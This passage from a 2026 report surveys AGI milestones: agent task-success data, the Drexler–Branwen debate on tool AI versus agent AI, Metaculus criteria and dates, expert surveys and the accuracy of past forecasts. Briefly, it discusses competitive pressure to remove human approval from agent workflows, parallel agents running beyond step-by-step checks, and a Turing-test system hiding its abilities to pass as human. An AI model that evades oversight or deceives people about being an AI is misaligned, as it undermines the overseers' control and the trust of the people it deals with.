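|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Ord's original rule assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. October's 46% should therefore fall to 21% for tasks twice as long, and March's 23% to 5%. The actual figures were 35% and 13%, so longer tasks again went better than the rule predicts.

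OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, though, and they probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes the success rate higher than it would be for all their tasks. As agents improve, researchers may also hand over harder work, which would hide some of the progress. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation could account for part of the rise.

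The average also covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. We would expect this gap if METR's horizons shrink because some tasks are far harder than others, and it gives researchers good reason to delegate the monitoring and handle the complex code themselves.

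Although the agents succeed less than half the time, the researchers find them very useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That shows how much an imperfect agent is worth to an expert who can pick the tasks and throw away the failures, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would achieve without the expert.

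Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. That is around level 4 on the autonomy scale in "Levels of AGI", where the AI leads and a person guides, but this milestone needs level 5.

Some experienced users are more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical work. Its writers concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, gave Fable 5.2 tasks that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. He then called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

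These verdicts are compatible with Epoch's. Models have trained more on software engineering than on any other field, and a computer can check much of the result, so agents are most likely to reach a professional's standard there first. Enthusiastic early users also tend to remember the most surprising success, whereas Epoch applied the same criteria to every piece of work. OpenAI left out an obvious piece of evidence about economically valuable work more broadly. It published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks from many occupations, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

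### Does anyone need a single agent?

It may not matter if no single AI can do a whole job unaided. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could provide every useful ability without any unified agent. He called this "comprehensive AI services". One service translates, another designs circuits, and others propose plans for people to choose from. Each has a limited task and stops when the task is done.

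Drexler's main argument is that new abilities can come from automating AI development. AI can do each of the tasks involved, such as gathering data, designing a network and testing it, and together these form a service that develops new services on request. People in an economy with that service can get any ability they want, including expert and superhuman ones, though no single system has all of them or pursues goals of its own in the world. Drexler accepted that people could also build general agents, but claimed that they would not need to.

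The writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay predates Drexler's report and responds to an earlier proposal to limit AI to giving advice and leave the actions to people. Many readers also treat it as the main reply to Drexler.

Branwen argues that a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. In stock trading, for example, no human can approve trades that take thousandths of a second. Branwen also argues that an agent can improve itself by learning to make good choices about which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. If so, agents will become better than tools even at a tool's work, such as answering questions.

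The disagreement is about how much people lose by staying involved. OpenAI's figures suggest that this loss is growing, which supports Branwen's economic argument. By October, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. More than two-thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, and nobody can check every step that four agents take.

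But the same researchers still decide what to work on and hand over tasks of limited length, which is close to what Drexler describes. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Keeping a person for that one decision costs very little. If most decisions are like this, competition will put only weak pressure on companies to remove people altogether.

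Drexler looks less right about specialisation. Astra can answer a question in a chat window, write software for hours or steer a robot arm. These uses differ mostly in the surrounding software and how much freedom the user gives the model. Services in 2026 are often one general model used in different settings. Once such a model exists, turning it into an agent takes little extra work, so it no longer matters much whether anyone needs an agent.

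A collection of services could also meet this milestone without being a single network. If it could find work, plan it and finish it without a person passing results from one part to another, it would count as one system for the same reason that a robot and its planner do. But if people keep choosing the goals and connecting the parts, an economy might automate most of its tasks without ever containing a human-level practical AI.

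### How far off is an unaided worker?

Human-level practical AI does not exist. Any job that involves handling objects is out of reach because, as with the previous milestone, robots are not reliable enough in unfamiliar places.

For work done entirely on a computer, the best systems are somewhere between a capable tool and a junior colleague. They finish about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers choose to give them, and they do a few recurring jobs, such as making Epoch's basic charts, well enough that a person need only glance at the result. In programming, they may already do much of what a professional does. Their remaining weaknesses are in judgement, learning from experience and noticing when something has gone wrong, so a person currently supplies all three.

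The gap is closing quickly. Success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and the best score in Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, if the two rounds are comparable. Neither number measures how well an agent would do after six months in the same job, when a human employee would know the customers, the software and the boss's habits.

Testing whether an agent can do a whole job would take a trial of at least six months, with the agent getting the same supervision as a new human employee. Such trials will have trouble keeping up with new models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November, when a six-month trial of Sol begun in June would still have been running, GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced GPT-6 Astra at the top of the company's range.

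## What dates do forecasters give for each milestone?

Several forecasters have dated milestones close to these three, but none has dated exactly these. As of October 2026, the median date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a "general" one. For AI that could take over nearly all human work, forecast dates range from 2027 to 2116.

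### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one community prediction and scores the users once the answer is known. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as answered.

A user called Anthony opened the first question in January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives them in full:

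- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, with a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas or a similar test. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" means.
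- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and explores all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A second user followed in August 2020 with harder tests. Matthew_Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required only that some people could pass them. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four:

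- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and sound, and do their best to expose it.
- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and other researchers compiled, with at least 75% on every subject.
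- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

A system needs to build the car only once and pass only one well-designed trial of the Turing test. Both questions also require a single unified system that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on a test question or report its progress while building the car.

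Each question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the first question, its author and two AI experts vote. For the second, a similar committee can also decide without a demonstration. Each question resolves to the date when the qualifying system was first publicly described. Brockman's and Huang's remarks in September did not resolve either question because they named no test.

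Forum users have sometimes cited the first question as the Metaculus date for AGI. An early version encouraged this by defining "an artificial general intelligence" by the same four tests. By March 2023, the definition referred only to an "AI system", and the title was about weakly general AI. The title has probably changed too. One of the question's web addresses refers to AGI, but this is weak evidence because the same question appears under several addresses. The second question has probably changed as well, because it opened in 2020 and now specifies a model kit from about 2021.

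### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The table gives the median date, followed by two dates in brackets. The community puts a 25% chance on the milestone arriving before the first of these and a 25% chance on it arriving after the second.

| When users made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| Early 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | – |
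| June 2025 | Feb 2027 (Nov 2025 to Dec 2029) | – |
| September 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to May 2030) | – |
| 13 October 2025 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 to Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
| June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| By October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

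The 2020 figure for weakly general AI is inferred from a report in The Decoder, which gave a median of January 2026 and said this was about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts. Longterm Wiki recorded the February 2026 figure.

Most of the change came in the first few years. After that, the date for weakly general AI, the first milestone, moved later for a while, even as models improved quickly. In June 2025, Metaculus users expected it in about 20 months, and a year later they expected it in about 24. Between then and October 2026, they moved the first date more than nine months earlier and the second more than two years earlier.

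In another question on the site, 357 users expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, which is, oddly, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up like this, and the two groups of forecasters differ, but the result suggests that many users regard the model car as a separate robotics problem that a superintelligence might not have solved.

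### Which tests are still unmet?

AI models had passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI by February 2026, according to Ethan Mollick, as reported in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Montezuma's Revenge test.

The count is somewhat generous. GPT-3 scored below 80% on Winogrande, the version of the Winograd test specified in the question, though later models are far stronger. GPT-4.5 passed as human in the experiment that Chen and colleagues cited, but those conversations lasted about five minutes, and the question requires a system that passes reliably. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail.

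The SAT test has a different problem, which is the training data. Astra does research mathematics, so school mathematics is no obstacle. But developers train their models on much of the public web, which contains many SAT papers, and they rarely publish what the data included. A strict judge could therefore refuse to credit any leading model with passing. A developer could satisfy the clause by filtering out the exams and training again, but this would be extremely expensive and would only confirm an ability that nobody doubts.

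Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player must make many correct moves in a row before earning any points. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so a current model could plausibly beat Montezuma's Revenge. However, someone would have to pay for the attempt, and 100 hours of play at four decisions a second comes to 1.44 million decisions. An AI company gains little from beating a game from the 1980s.

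Forecasters may also never have seen the game as the main obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time that the weakly general question allows. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters expected this by April 2026, while Metaculus users put weakly general AI at November 2027. Either the two groups disagreed about the game, or the larger group, which was forecasting weakly general AI, expected a further delay from the other tests, the requirement for a unified system or getting a result accepted. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against an early date because of both the game and the unified-system clause.

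The September 2027 date is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run the tests, document the training data and announce the result. The ability will probably exist before then.

More work remains to pass the tests for general AI. Current models can probably meet the exam and programming thresholds, although faulty questions in an old benchmark could lower even a perfect programmer's score. The two-hour Turing test is harder to judge. A system would have to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, because multiplying six-digit numbers instantly would make it unconvincing as a human. Developers also train their assistants to say that they are AI, so a company would need to build a special version for the test.

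Building the car depends on the robot's ability, and today's robots fall short. In RoboDojo, Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precise tasks. But the criterion requires only one success, which makes it easier to meet. Suppose the kit takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, the success rate that Google DeepMind's robot reached on the Mercedes line. If it cannot repair mistakes, it will finish the car in 0.96^100, or 1.7%, of attempts. In 100 attempts, it would still have an 82% chance of building at least one complete car, so a developer could meet the criterion with a robot too unreliable to employ.

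### Surveys of researchers

In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference about four separate milestones: passing a Turing test, doing third-grade schoolwork, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human level. The median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. Respondents disagreed about the order and dates of the milestones. The sample was small and consisted of people who already took AGI seriously.

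Later surveys used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but defined it in different ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, as quoted by Open Philanthropy, is an AI that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts sets a much higher standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

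In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2047. They gave the same chance of full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound almost the same because occupations consist of tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites both dates as a reason not to rely on expert surveys. It also cites how much forecasts change when respondents are asked for a year instead of a probability.

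The 2023 survey put HLMI at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey, which gave 2060. The 2023 survey is already partly out of date, because the researchers who answered it had seen GPT-4 but no model that could work through a long task with tools.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, known as LEAP, questions the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

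- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

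The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though people often quote that date without its condition. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. The dates also include any time the panel needs to reach agreement, which could be long, given how the debate over Astra went.

Superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 about twice the probability in 2026 that they gave in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the definitions differ. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, they gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The 2026 answers imply a little over 40% by 2050.

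In another part of LEAP, panelists had to divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) pointed out that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so panelists who expected less had no good option. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because a panelist who doubts that AGI will come this century can give a low probability.

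### Forecasters who date the stages separately

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, from "full" AGI, which can do everything human minds can do, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. He has long given a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI some years later. His date for minimal AGI has hardly changed since about 2000, when, according to the AI Futures Project, he predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain.

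The AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has the most detailed sequence. It dates five stages, most of them defined by what AI can do inside an AI company:

1. An Automated Coder can replace all of a company's programmers. The company would sooner dismiss them than stop using AI for coding.
2. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the human researchers obsolete too. It matches the best of them at "research taste", which means choosing good experiments and learning from them.
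3. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the median one. The gap is twice as large.
4. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. Artificial superintelligence is as far above the best people as the third stage requires, but in virtually all cognitive tasks.

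In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each dated the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

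The three agree fairly closely on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. Call the speed-up that AI gives programmers u, so u = 2 means they work twice as fast. The method assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at regular intervals of d months until it reaches the value for an Automated Coder:

months to go = d × log₂((u at the goal − 1) / (u today − 1))

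Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the goal, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If today's speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date becomes spring 2030. If the speed-up is 2 and the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date is November 2027.

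The group brought its dates forward sharply on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Until then, Kokotajlo had given the earliest dates in the group, with only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

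The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several cruder methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

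However, METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times, and a value near 1.3 would remove most of the reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors. The different methods support each other less than they seem to, because several of them extrapolate from the same recent period of fast progress.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions in October with the words "AGI 2027". The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, pointed out that the report doesn't define AGI for this prediction, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly. The report's other predictions cover the next twelve months, and Benaich grades them each year. He counted two of the ten from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

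### Which milestone does each date belong to?

| Forecast | Date | Nearest milestone | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Sep 2027 | Weak generalized AI | needs no hearing or robot, but does need good mathematics |
| Metaculus, general AI | Nov 2030 | General-purpose multimodal AI | four tests in place of every task |
| Legg, minimal AGI | even odds by 2028 | General-purpose multimodal AI | no body |
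| LEAP, AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | General-purpose multimodal AI | no body; standard of the top 10% of professionals |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2047 | General-purpose multimodal AI | better than people and cheaper; different machines may do different tasks |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | 2116 | Human-level practical AI | every occupation, better and more cheaply |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Nov 2027 to Jan 2030 | none | software only |
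| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Human-level practical AI | no body; standard of the best experts |

The first row has the most misleading label. Weak generalized AI already exists, at least if a team of connected networks counts as one system, but the Metaculus question remains open because it tests other things.

General-purpose multimodal AI is the milestone closest to the LEAP and AI Impacts definitions of AGI and HLMI because both definitions refer to tasks, but they require much more than ordinary human performance. A system that did each task as well as an average trained worker would reach the milestone but meet neither definition. Respondents would therefore probably have given dates earlier than 2047 and 2050 if the surveys had asked about average performance.

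Müller and Bostrom's definition, most professions at the level of a typical person, is closer to human-level practical AI than anything in the table. The introduction to the first Metaculus question cites a survey in which half of the researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while a fifth thought it would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of experts with that wording recently. The newest forecasts are instead for AI that matches the best experts at cognitive work, and none gives a separate date for a machine that can also do an ordinary person's physical work.

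### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Some predictions based on computing power gave dates that were far too early. In 1988, Hans Moravec expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil, like Legg, settled on the late 2020s, and it is too early to judge that prediction. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2050, based on the computation needed to train something like a human brain. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, but the AI Futures Project says that with newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

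Metaculus users have also been too early in recent years, at least by their own criteria. Their median date for weakly general AI was once 18 October 2025 and later January 2026, and in early 2025 Metaculus still showed 2026. The first two dates passed without the question resolving. That alone does not make the forecasts bad, because a median should be too early half the time.

For specific abilities, by contrast, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months.

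Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

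Other measures show the same direction with smaller errors:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
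| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than the panel's average, so most panelists missed by more. He is evaluating a set of forecasts that includes his own, but anyone can check the numbers.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives company leaders a less favourable record. By September, the site had settled five of the eleven predictions it follows, and only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample favours failures because the site picks the loudest claims, and those with the earliest deadlines are judged first. The site also counts as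 wrong several near misses that Todd's rule of thumb would count as reasonable forecasts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has been more accurate than most forecasts. It described AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%. By November, it judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

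The group's dates moved later and then earlier in the meantime. In December 2025, an improved model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A forecaster should change a date when the evidence changes, but moves this large within a year show how uncertain any single version is.

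According to Longterm Wiki, several major outlets exaggerated one of these delays by comparing the old most likely year for AGI with the new median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. If 2027 gets 15% of the probability and each later year gets less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median can easily fall in the 2030s.

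*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its main predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would become less important.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most of the others he examined expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he finds that none has appeared. They were wrong about mathematics, programming and company revenue. Moving every date forward because a Millennium problem seems to have been solved 28 years early assumes that AI will also beat the forecasts for physical work and unsupervised jobs. Hardly any of the forecasts that have come due so far test either.

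## Why do the dates differ, and must they come in this order?

Metaculus users expect general AI about three years after weakly general AI. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected 69 years between the automation of every task and the automation of every occupation. Such gaps may come partly from real extra difficulty and partly from the wording of the questions. The order also depends on definitions, and it can change if the definition of AGI doesn't require a body.

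### The ordering rule

The three milestones are nested, so a system can't reach a later one without having reached the earlier ones. For any year t, therefore:

P(later milestone by t) ≤ P(earlier milestone by t)

Someone who gives human-level practical AI a 30% chance by 2035 has to give general-purpose multimodal AI at least a 30% chance by then. The same applies at 50%, so the median date for human-level practical AI can't be earlier than the one for general-purpose multimodal AI. The medians can be equal, since one new system might reach both milestones at once.

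The rule applies to one forecaster using one set of definitions, so dates from different groups can break it without anyone being inconsistent. The LEAP experts' median for AI that beats most professionals is 2050, if it comes this century. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the very best experts before 2028, so the more demanding milestone has the earlier date. The two forecasts were made half a year apart, and LEAP also requires a low running cost, but the dates differ mostly because the two groups disagree about AI.

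### Why medians do not add up

It is tempting to date a later milestone by taking the median date of the earlier one and adding the median wait. This usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose the earlier milestone falls in 2026, 2028 or 2036, with equal chances. The further wait is 1, 2 or 12 years, also with equal chances, and does not depend on when the earlier milestone came. There are nine equally likely dates for the later one:

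| Earlier milestone | Wait of 1 year | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2038 |
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2036 | 2037 | 2038 | 2048 |

The median of the nine dates, the fifth in order, is 2037, which is later than the 2030 you get by adding the median wait of 2 years to the median date of 2028. One long delay at either stage is enough to make the total late, and five of the nine combinations contain at least one. Means, unlike medians, can be added, so the mean date of 2030 plus the mean wait of 5 years gives 2035, the mean of the nine dates.

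The result also depends on the two stages being independent. If whatever brings the earlier milestone forward also shortens the wait, a 2026 date might always come with a 1-year wait, 2028 with 2 years and 2036 with 12. The later milestone then falls in 2027, 2030 or 2048, and adding the two medians gives the right answer. Real milestones probably lie between these cases, because faster AI research would bring all of them forward but trouble with robot hands would delay only some. The three years between the two Metaculus medians are therefore not the wait that users expect, and a forecaster who thinks each stage will probably be quick can still expect a late finish.

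### Where a gap can come from

The most obvious reason for a milestone to have a later date is that it requires a harder ability. The Metaculus question on general AI requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, while the question on weakly general AI includes no physical task.

A stricter definition can delay a milestone by years even if it requires no new ability. Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI precise by requiring a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of American occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. For someone interested in unemployment, he suggested 70% of occupations, a year of training and human cost. For someone worried about losing control of AI, he suggested matching the 90th-percentile worker in a few occupations,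 such as AI research and computer security, at any cost. The cost limit alone could matter a good deal, because if the cost of running a given ability fell tenfold each year, it would take four years to fall from 10,000 times human cost to human cost.

Deployment takes time as well. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when people use it widely and the date when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

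The wording of a question can also move the date, even when the definition stays the same. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts split its respondents at random. One half gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half gave the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. The first half's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

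### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, are a good test of the ordering rule. If an occupation is one large task, a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the median date for full automation should be no later than the one for HLMI. Yet AI Impacts found it to be more than 60 years later in each of its surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates.

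Both definitions require machines to work better and more cheaply than people, and both exclude work where being human is essential, such as serving on a jury. A stricter standard therefore cannot explain the difference in dates.

The gap between tasks and occupations appears in the raw answers examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so the statistical analysis did not create it either. Among people who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 50% for all tasks within 40 years but only 10% for all occupations within 50.

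The 2116 date is much weaker. The people who gave probabilities for full automation gave none for years after 2073, so the date depends on extending fitted curves far beyond their answers. Adamczewski also found that opinion about 2080 and 2100 splits into two clusters, with people in one giving full automation almost no chance and people in the other treating it as nearly certain, so a date between the two reflects the views of few people in either.

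Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. One is that respondents thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. Sarma and colleagues also read the 2116 estimate this way, describing it as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", even though AI Impacts had tried to rule out that reading.

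Respondents' other answers count against another possible explanation, that they pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics. Science came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. People who thought physical work was the main obstacle would surely have named electricians and plumbers more often.

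The examples respondents considered first probably had some effect on their answers. Before dating full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for the occupation they expected to last longest. Anyone who has just given a late date for one job will want to give a date at least as late for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question had considered four tasks from a list that included folding laundry. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, but this would explain a gap of decades only if the other respondents were expecting a catastrophe.

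The remaining explanation is that people think a job involves more than its tasks. It also involves deciding what to do next, noticing mistakes and dealing with whatever comes up, and these abilities separate human-level practical AI from general-purpose multimodal AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found a similar pattern in an October 2026 survey. 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. Manual jobs explain part of the difference for the general public, but much less for people at a software company. Workers may be right that their jobs are hard to automate, or they may overestimate the difficulty.

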